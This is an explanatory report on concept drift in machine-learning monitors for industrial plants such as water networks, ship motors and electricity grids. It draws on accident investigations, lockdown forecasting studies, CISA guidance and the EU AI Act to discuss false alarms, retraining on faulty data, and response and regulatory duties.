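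They then reversed the direction of each change, so that the motors ran hotter than predicted, as they might with weaker fans. The uncorrected monitor raised 189 false alarms, while the corrected versions raised 4 and 10. Since the test data cover roughly 67 motor-years, the uncorrected monitor raised nearly three false alarms a year per motor, compared with one every 7 to 17 years for the corrected versions. But the corrected versions missed 95 faults, while the uncorrected monitor missed only 58, probably because predictions that are too low make a monitor quicker to raise any alarm.

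A crew that stops a healthy motor because of a false alarm loses propulsion unnecessarily. Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues warn that false alarms in factories can cause production stoppages and unnecessary maintenance costs. A needless stop can also be dangerous, because restarting the plant carries its own risks. If false alarms are frequent, operators may begin to ignore the monitor and miss real faults that it detects.

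### A model that learns the leak

Suppose the water company's model predicts the daily average pressure at sensor 2 from the other five sensors. It raises an alarm when the actual pressure is more than 0.3 metres below the prediction. Every Sunday night, the software retrains the model on the latest seven days of data.

On a Friday, a pipe cracks near sensor 2, and the pressure there drops by 0.5 metres relative to the other sensors. The crack then widens, adding 0.02 metres to the drop each day. We assume retraining lowers the model's prediction by the average drop over the week of training data.

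| End of week | Drop caused by the leak (m) | Error without retraining (m) | Error with weekly retraining (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54, alarm | 0.54, alarm |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.68, alarm | 0.46, alarm |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.82, alarm | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.80, alarm | 0.20 |
| 26 | 4.04 | 4.04, alarm | 0.20 |

The alarm sounds for ten days and then stops, although the leak is larger than when the alarm began. The first retraining uses data from four normal days and three leaking ones, so the pressure still registers as too low. The second uses only data from the leaking network, and from then on the model's error never exceeds 0.20 metres, the pressure drop caused by ten days of leak growth.

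Weekly retraining has the same weakness as the moving reference described earlier. The alarm now responds to how fast the leak grows and hardly at all to its size, so a leak that started from nothing and grew at this speed would never set it off. If a crew repaired the pipe in week 26, the pressure would jump about 4 metres above the prediction, and a model that also checked for high pressure would report the repair as a fault.

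Slow leaks are hard to detect even without weekly retraining. In the L-Town data for 2019, Melnikov and colleagues detected only four of the nine slow-growing leaks, with delays of 6 to 21 days, but detected sudden leaks in less than half a day.

Tveten and Stakkeland say the worst case for a method like theirs is that it adapts to a fault. To guard against this, they exclude the most recent readings from the correction, ideally over a period longer than any overheating event could last. This works for motors because their faults develop over hours, while the changes the method is meant to correct for last more than a day. A leak can grow for months, so the same safeguard would mean ignoring the last few months of data, and the model would always be a season out of date.

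Another safeguard is to learn only from normal readings. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) describes a method that skips the update whenever it classifies a new reading as a fault. In the example, it would leave out the days with alarms, so the alarm would continue until somebody dealt with it. But readings from the slow leak that never sets off an alarm would still enter the training data, and the model would never learn the lower pressures of the new housing estate unless somebody approved them.

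*Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) describes a method that keeps a set of normal patterns and switches them on and off as conditions change, so that it does not gradually come to treat an intermittent anomaly as normal. The method decides whether to accept an unfamiliar pattern partly by how often it occurs in recent data. A permanent leak affects the data continuously, so this check may do little to stop the method from accepting the leak as normal.

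A limit on the total correction, which Tveten and Stakkeland mention as a simple extension, would help more here. If the prediction could move no more than 0.5 metres from a level an engineer had approved, the alarm would stop for six days, return on the Sunday of week 3 and stay on. The limit would have to be wide enough for ordinary seasonal changes, so a leak whose effect stayed within it could go undetected.

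### Acting on a wrong explanation

A wrong explanation can delay the repair and make the original problem worse. If a leak lowers the pressure but the software attributes the drop to new customers, the operator might speed up the pump to serve them. Raising the pressure from 50 to 55 metres would push about 5% more water through a round hole, and the extra pressure might break an already weak pipe.

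The operator might also approve the lower readings as training data, and the model would then learn to treat the leak as normal. Requiring an engineer to confirm each update therefore helps only if the engineer has good information about why the readings dropped.

No published case seems to show a drift explanation misleading an operator in a working plant. But few operators appear to have received such explanations, so the lack of cases is weak evidence about the risk. The Texas City accident, described below, shows how a plausible but wrong explanation can lead a crew to the wrong action even when no learned model is involved.

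### What limits the harm and what spreads it

A safety shutdown system stops equipment when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, regardless of what any model predicts. In the ship study, a limit of 130°C caught all 1,000 simulated faults in every scenario, but typically only 15 minutes before the motor failed, while the corrected monitors gave 42 to 56 minutes' warning. The researchers note that setting the limit that low required detailed data on how the motors normally run.

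The fixed limit is not fully independent of the learned monitor, because both use the same winding sensors. A sensor that reads too low would weaken both, and both could miss a hotspot far from any sensor.

Physical limits also contain the damage. A pump can produce only a limited amount of pressure, so a bad command from a model cannot raise the pressure indefinitely. A relief valve opens if the pressure gets too high, though the fluid it releases has to go somewhere safe.

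An error in one sensor can do more harm when several models rely on it. Suppose three models each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, all three will miss about one fault in a thousand. But if they share a sensor and it is wrong, all three may be wrong together, and an operator may take their agreement as confirmation.

The risk also depends on whether the model advises operators or controls equipment directly. Operators have a chance to check bad advice, although they may not if they are tired or overloaded. A model that controls valves can act on a wrong prediction immediately. CISA and ASD's ACSC, its Australian counterpart, warn that with such systems "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them".

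### Electricity forecasts in the 2020 lockdowns

The best-documented failures of predictive models caused by drift happened in the electricity industry during the Covid-19 pandemic. Grid operators need demand forecasts to decide which power stations to run. When governments closed businesses and told people to stay at home, demand fell and its daily pattern changed within days.

*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) measures the lockdown's effect on the type of model that the electricity company EDF, the authors' employer, mainly uses. The model relies on the calendar, the temperature and recent demand. The table shows the average percentage error of this model and several adapted versions.

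| Model | Before lockdown | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Slow adaptation, no information about the lockdown | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Slow adaptation, told when the lockdown began | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Faster adaptation, no information about the lockdown | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Faster adaptation, told when the lockdown began | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
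| Weighted combination of many models | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

In the first month, the standard model's typical error rose from about 1,100 to nearly 3,000 megawatts, roughly the output of two or three nuclear reactors. Experts had to correct the forecasts by hand. Obst and colleagues describe high costs for producers and grid operators and a threat to the network's proper functioning, but they don't report a power cut.

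The table also suggests that knowing what caused a change helps. When the slow version had to detect the change from the data alone, it hardly improved on the standard model in the first month. When the researchers supplied the date of the break, so that it could adjust quickly from that day, its error fell by two fifths. Everybody in France knew about the lockdown, but a company facing an unexplained change would not have had this advantage.

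Data from Italy, which had gone into lockdown a week before France, also helped, but only at first. A French model adjusted with Italian data had a typical error of 1,984 megawatts on the first two days, compared with 3,005 for the standard model. Over the last seven weeks, its error was 6.09%, almost twice the standard model's, because Italian demand recovered sooner.

The pandemic's effect on electricity load forecasts differed between countries. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) compares grid operators' published forecasts for selected days in April 2019 and April 2020. California's forecasts were 1.28% too high in 2019 and 5.39% too high in 2020, even though people had been staying at home for more than a month and the operators had made manual adjustments. The researchers say Germany's errors also grew, but their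 figures show forecasts that were 3.51% too low in 2019 and 2.49% too high in 2020, a smaller error in the opposite direction.

*Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) reports that some models' errors almost tripled, and that both retraining on new data and adding information about people's movements reduced them. Waiting for the old pattern to return would not always have worked. *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (Prabowo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that electricity use at a building complex in central Melbourne did not fully return to its earlier pattern after the first lockdown ended.

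Evidence from other industries is more limited. The ship study covers a real change in real motors, but the faults were simulated. The steel studies described earlier did not measure damage.

### Texas City, 2005

Official accident investigations give a better idea of what can happen when the information in a control room no longer matches the plant. Neither of the two accidents described here involved the failure of a learned model.

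On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers had overfilled a 52-metre tower while starting up the unit that contained it. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) compares the liquid level the operators saw with the actual level.

| Time | Level on the display | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 2.64 m | 20 m |
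| 11:50 | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 13:04 | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The explosion came at 13:20. For two hours, the display had indicated a slowly falling level while the tower filled up.

The level instrument covered only the bottom of the tower and worked by buoyancy, so technicians had to set it for the density of the liquid. It was set for a liquid 0.8 times as dense as water, but the hot liquid in the tower was only about 0.55 times as dense as water. As the liquid grew hotter and less dense, it supported the instrument's float less, and the reading fell. The instrument's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower was used for a different process with a different liquid. The sheet was in an engineer's office, and technicians did not normally receive it.

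The instrument's error resembles real drift because the relation between buoyancy and level had changed while the instrument still used old settings. A model trained on its readings would have had the same error.

A separate high-level alarm also failed to sound, and the glass for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to read for years. Leaking valves had hindered repairs to the level instrument and the alarm, and probably the cleaning of the glass, so devices meant to back each other up shared a weakness. The level instrument's own alarm went off at 3:09 that morning and stayed on until the explosion, but crews routinely filled the tower above the level that triggered it.

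At 12:41, the pressure in the tower rose because the rising liquid was compressing the gas above it. The crew thought the bottom of the tower was overheating, as it had in earlier start-ups, and opened a valve to release gas. The pressure fell, which would have seemed to confirm their explanation, but the tower was still filling. The relief valves later opened as intended and sent the liquid to a stack that had no flare to burn it off, and the liquid erupted from the top.

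Faulty readings were only one cause. The crew had also departed from the written procedure, the shifts had not shared information properly, and managers had postponed repairs. The board blamed failings throughout BP in its press release, *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes "Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels"* (2007). A better level reading might have prevented the explosion, but several other changes might have prevented it too.

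### The North American blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power failure left 50 million people without electricity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had stopped working shortly after 14:14. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* found that nobody in the control room realised this for over an hour, although the company's computer staff knew of problems and were working on them. The control room had no alarm to signal that the alarm system had failed. The operators used outdated information on their screens to dismiss warnings from others.

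A second failure more closely resembles drift. MISO, which oversaw the region's grid, used a state estimator, a tool that combines measurements with a mathematical model of the network to estimate conditions on every line. At 14:02, a high-voltage line in southern Ohio touched a tree and switched off, but MISO's model still listed it as in service. The model no longer fitted the measurements, so the estimator could not find a solution. At 15:09, an engineer suspected that line, but an operator mistakenly said it was working. About 20 minutes later, they learned from a neighbouring grid organisation that it was out of service.

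The line's loss had no significant effect on FirstEnergy's part of the grid. The task force concluded that it contributed to the blackout only by helping to disable the estimator. MISO had the estimator and its related tools fully working again at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade of failures began.

The estimator at least failed visibly. A learned model would probably have kept making predictions from an outdated representation of the network, with no sign that anything was wrong.

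The two accidents show that outdated assumptions can survive in a plant for decades, trained operators can trust a wrong display for hours, and backup devices can fail together. A learned model that drifts could cause harm through the same weaknesses. But the accidents cannot show how likely this is, and investigators study the cases that end in disaster rather than the many in which an outdated instrument does no harm.

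### How serious the risk is

Some engineers would regard drift mainly as a problem of cost and quality, because most learned models in plants predict or advise, while separate systems shut down dangerous equipment. The documented consequences are bad forecasts, extra work and lost money. Experts could correct the forecasts even during the lockdowns, which changed demand in whole countries within days.

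The ship figures show how much this view depends on the safeguards. Suppose the shutdown system fails to act on 1 fault in 100, independently of the learned monitor. With the correction for drift, 30 faults in 1,000 get past the monitor and 0.3 get past both. Without it, 68 get past the monitor and 0.68 get past both. Leaving the drift uncorrected more than doubles the risk, but the risk stays small. If the company trusts the monitor so much that it neglects the shutdown system, and that system then fails on 1 fault in 10, 6.8 faults in 1,000 get past both without the correction.

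Those who see drift as a serious safety risk can point out that safeguards often share weaknesses, as they did at Texas City. Companies may also give models more control over time. A shutdown system protects only against dangers for which someone has set a limit, and a slow leak may never cross one, even though it carries the contamination risk that Vaquet and colleagues mention.

Neither these studies nor the guidance from CISA and its partners describes an accident caused by drift in a learned model. This is only weak evidence that the safeguards work, because companies may not publish such incidents, and an investigator who finds a missed alarm may not check whether the model behind it was out of date.

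On present evidence, the view that drift is a cost and quality problem seems right when the model only advises and the plant has a well-maintained shutdown system with its own sensors. It is much less convincing when the model controls equipment directly, the shutdown system relies on the same sensors as the model, or the harm builds up too slowly to cross any fixed limit.

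## Responding to drift and the rules that apply

After a drift alarm, the operating company has to decide what to do about the plant and what to do about the model.

### Choosing a response

| Response | Evidence that supports it | Example in the water district |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running and watch | The change is small, other instruments look normal, and waiting costs little | Pressure sags at all six sensors in the first hot week of June |
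| Inspect or recalibrate a sensor | The sensor disagrees with a second instrument at the same spot | A portable gauge shows 50.0 metres where sensor 4 shows 49.2 |
| Repair equipment | Several readings fit a physical fault, and an inspection confirms it | Night flow has risen, and a crew hears water escaping near sensor 2 |
| Retrain the model | The change is lasting, and somebody has confirmed a healthy cause | Records list 150 new homes, and night flow has risen no more than they would explain |
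| Fall back to a simpler model or manual control | The model is unreliable, but operators can run the plant without it | A new main causes constant false alarms, so operators go by night flow for now |
| Shut down | A dangerous quantity is near its limit, or no trustworthy instrument measures it | Pressure keeps climbing and the operator cannot lower it |

How much evidence an operator needs before acting depends on the consequences of a mistake. In the earlier cost example, stopping the plant made sense whenever the chance of a fault was above 5%, so an operator may have to shut down on weak evidence. Checking a sensor needs little justification because it only takes a technician's visit. Retraining usually needs more caution than it seems to, because a model retrained on data from a fault will stop detecting that fault.

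An operator who decides to watch a change needs a deadline for reviewing it and a limit that triggers an earlier review. For example, the operator might decide to review the pressure at sensor 2 on Thursday, or immediately if it falls another 0.2 metres. Without a deadline and a limit, operators can stop noticing the alarm, as with the level alarm at Texas City that stayed on for ten hours.

A drift alarm alone is a poor reason to retrain a model. Solozobov cites research, mostly from finance, on monitors that treat every shift in the data as a loss of accuracy and so cause false alarms and unnecessary retraining.

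It is harder to decide when to stop relying on a leak detector than on a forecasting model, because the detector's large errors may be caused by a leak rather than a bad model. The company therefore needs another measure of performance, such as the share of recent alarms that crews confirmed. If nine of the last ten alarms were false, the operator could go back to checking the flow between 2 and 4 am, which needs no learned model.

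### Checking a retrained model

The first requirement is clean reference data, meaning readings from a period when the plant had no faults. For the housing estate, that would be several whole weeks after people had moved in, with no open repair jobs and no unexplained rise in night flow. An old network may never have been free of leaks, as in the L-Town data, so "clean" often means only that nobody knows of a fault. The company should record which faults it ruled out and how.

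An engineer can also run the new model on healthy readings from before the change. In the earlier example of weekly retraining, those readings would be on average 0.62 metres higher than the model trained on the second week's data predicts. Retraining for the housing estate would produce a similar shift, so this does not prove that there is a leak, but it gives the engineer a number to explain. If the shift is just as large at 3 am, when the new residents are asleep, their water use is probably not the whole cause.

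The second check is whether the new model still detects known faults. The company can take recent healthy readings, subtract the pressure drops that past or simulated leaks would cause, and count how many of these leaks the model detects. Even if it detects all 50 leaks in a test, its true miss rate could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Testing 50 copies of one leak would give weaker evidence than testing 50 different leaks.

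If the software retrains on a schedule, the test has to include the retraining. Otherwise, a model that has learned to treat a slow leak as normal may still pass by detecting a sudden new one. Feeding the software a simulated leak that grows over 26 weeks, with every update switched on, would reveal this problem.

The new model can then run beside the old one on live data, controlling no equipment and sending its alarms only to engineers. Solozobov describes this as standard practice at large payment processors, but notes that the error rates of such industry practices are unknown. In the water district, a four-week trial would provide fairly good evidence about false alarms but much less about missed leaks. If there were no false alarms, the true rate would probably be below one every nine days. But if a new leak appears every two months on average, there is a 63% chance that none would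 appear during the trial.

Because the two models share the same sensors, their disagreements are more useful than their agreement. When only one model raises an alarm, the company should find out why before switching over.

Responding to drift is harder when true values arrive late. Some software estimates a model's accuracy from how confident its predictions are, but Solozobov points out that drift can make this confidence misleading, usually by making the model seem more accurate than it is. A sintering plant should therefore wait for enough laboratory results before it relies on a new quality model.

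Finally, the company should keep the old model with its settings and thresholds, and decide in advance what would trigger a return to it. But after a lasting change, the old model no longer matches the plant. Going back to the model from before the housing estate would bring back its false burst alarm, so the company also needs a fallback that does not depend on either model.

### The December 2025 guidance

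The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, published with seven partner agencies on 3 December 2025, supports much of this procedure. It recommends testing AI systems first on separate test equipment, then in more realistic settings with real hardware, and only then in production. It also advises companies to define a known good state that they can restore from a backup.

The agencies' main remedy for model drift is monitoring. They say companies should log the inputs and outputs of their AI systems, set safe operating limits and look for unusual results. In their example, a model predicts when equipment will need downtime, and a statistical control chart flags unusual predictions. The agencies also want companies to know how many false alarms to expect compared with real ones.

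The recommendation that companies keep refining their models with new plant data to reduce errors needs care. The guidance includes no warning that the new data may contain a fault, as they did in the weekly retraining example.

The agencies warn that an opaque model makes errors harder to diagnose and recovery slower. They suggest using interpretable models where possible and ask operators to request clear documentation of how a system reaches its outputs, but they consider it an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for operational technology. They say more firmly that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". This would rule out letting a language model decide whether a drift alarm is safe to ignore, but might still allow one to put another system's diagnosis into words.

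Staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, so the guidance recommends training them to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or their own senses. Operators can rely on manual control as a fallback only if they have practised it recently.

The agencies also recommend:

- keeping a person involved when AI could actively control equipment
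- setting thresholds for a return to non-AI systems
- adding AI failures, and ways to bypass the AI, to existing safety and incident plans
- negotiating the right to switch off AI features that vendors build into their products.

The guidance states in its disclaimer that "All actions taken under this document are voluntary". The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, which the guidance recommends, is also voluntary. It warns that drift may make AI systems need more frequent maintenance. Existing regulations for each sector still apply to a plant that adds AI, and the agencies tell companies to take them into account. The agencies also note that international AI standards are mostly written for ordinary computer systems, so an operating company may find little in them about equipment such as valves and pumps.

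### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date for critical infrastructure is 2 December 2027.

The high-risk category includes AI safety components used to run road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or to supply water, gas, heating or electricity. The 2026 regulation defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety do not count.

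The European Commission's draft guidelines interpret this narrowly, and the law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, calls the conditions "a narrow gateway". In its examples, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* includes AI used as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network, but excludes a tool that predicts maintenance needs for a gas pipeline while separate safety systems keep working.

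By that reasoning, a model that stands in for a broken pressure sensor would probably be high-risk, while a leak detector that only suggests where to send a crew probably would not. But the boundary is unclear, because anomaly detection in electricity grids appears on both lists. It is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability or shutdowns, but not when it only adds to the information an operator checks. A drift alarm in a control room could easily do both. The Commission also says on its page about the draft guidelines that the examples are not exhaustive and may change.

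Steel mills are not on the critical-infrastructure list. The Commission has to add comparable requirements for AI safety components in factory machines to the EU's machinery rules, and these have to apply by 2 August 2028.

Many existing systems will also be exempt from the requirements, because the Act will apply to a system in service before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may matter for some municipal utilities. It is unclear whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change. If replacing an outdated model does count and retraining it does not, some companies may keep retraining old models for longer than they should.

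### What the Act requires

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. A water company that builds and uses its own leak detector is both provider and deployer.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through a backup or fail-safe plan. The consistency requirement comes close to a requirement to deal with drift, because a model that is accurate at installation but wrong two years later is not performing consistently.

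Providers of systems that keep learning must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data used in later operations. A leak detector that retrains itself arguably creates such a loop, because data from any leak it misses goes into its next training set. It is uncertain whether the rule covers this case, since a provider could object that the leak, rather than the model, changed the data.

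Human oversight comes under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's current text. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and detect and address unexpected performance
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override that output
- stop the system safely.

*Article 12 Record-keeping*, as reproduced by SpringLex, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's summary of *Article 26* adds that deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. Six months of logs is too little for investigating slow drift. An engineer who wants to know whether this summer's pressures differ from last summer's needs more than a year of records, and a sensor may drift for more than six months before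 anyone notices.

Under Article 26, the deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and report risks. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), includes a duty to suspend use of the system when there is a risk. If a safety component drifts, switching to a fallback could therefore be a legal duty, and a company without a fallback might have to stop the process.

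In the European Commission's text, *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life after release. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan, three months before the high-risk requirements start. Solozobov argues that such monitoring rules assume that true outcomes are available, when they may arrive months later. For example, a provider could collect a lot of data from water companies and still not know which leaks its model had missed.

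Providers must also report serious incidents. For infrastructure, recital 155 of the Act describes these as serious and irreversible disruptions. A leak that a drifting model misses for six months would probably not qualify unless it also harmed people, property or the environment, so the rule may do little to fill the gap in public records of such failures.

### Whether any rule requires drift to be explained

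Neither the AI Act nor the December 2025 guidance explicitly requires a company to explain why its data changed. Both address whether people can monitor the AI system and understand its output. Suppose a high-risk model in the water district starts to make larger errors after engineers open a new main. The company could notice the errors, interpret the alarms as the manual describes, switch to a backup and log everything without finding out that the new main caused the errors.

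Article 14 provides the strongest argument for a duty to explain drift. It requires that operators be able to "address" unexpected performance and interpret the output correctly, and both are difficult if they cannot tell a leak from a faulty sensor. A regulator could reasonably ask the provider how operators are meant to tell the difference. But the provider could respond by giving them a checklist and a portable gauge, and the Act does not seem to require more.

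The Act's right to an explanation does not help either. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's text, gives people affected by certain decisions the right to learn what part the AI system played, but it excludes critical infrastructure. Even without that exclusion, it would entitle customers to explanations of decisions, so it would not give operators an explanation of a change in the data.

A strict duty to explain drift would probably be premature. Some causes cannot be identified from the available readings, and companies under pressure to name one might give operators confident but wrong explanations. A narrower rule could require companies, before they retrain a safety-related model, to record what they checked, which causes they ruled out and what remains unknown. Companies could do this with existing methods, and the next engineer to investigate would know which readings to distrust.
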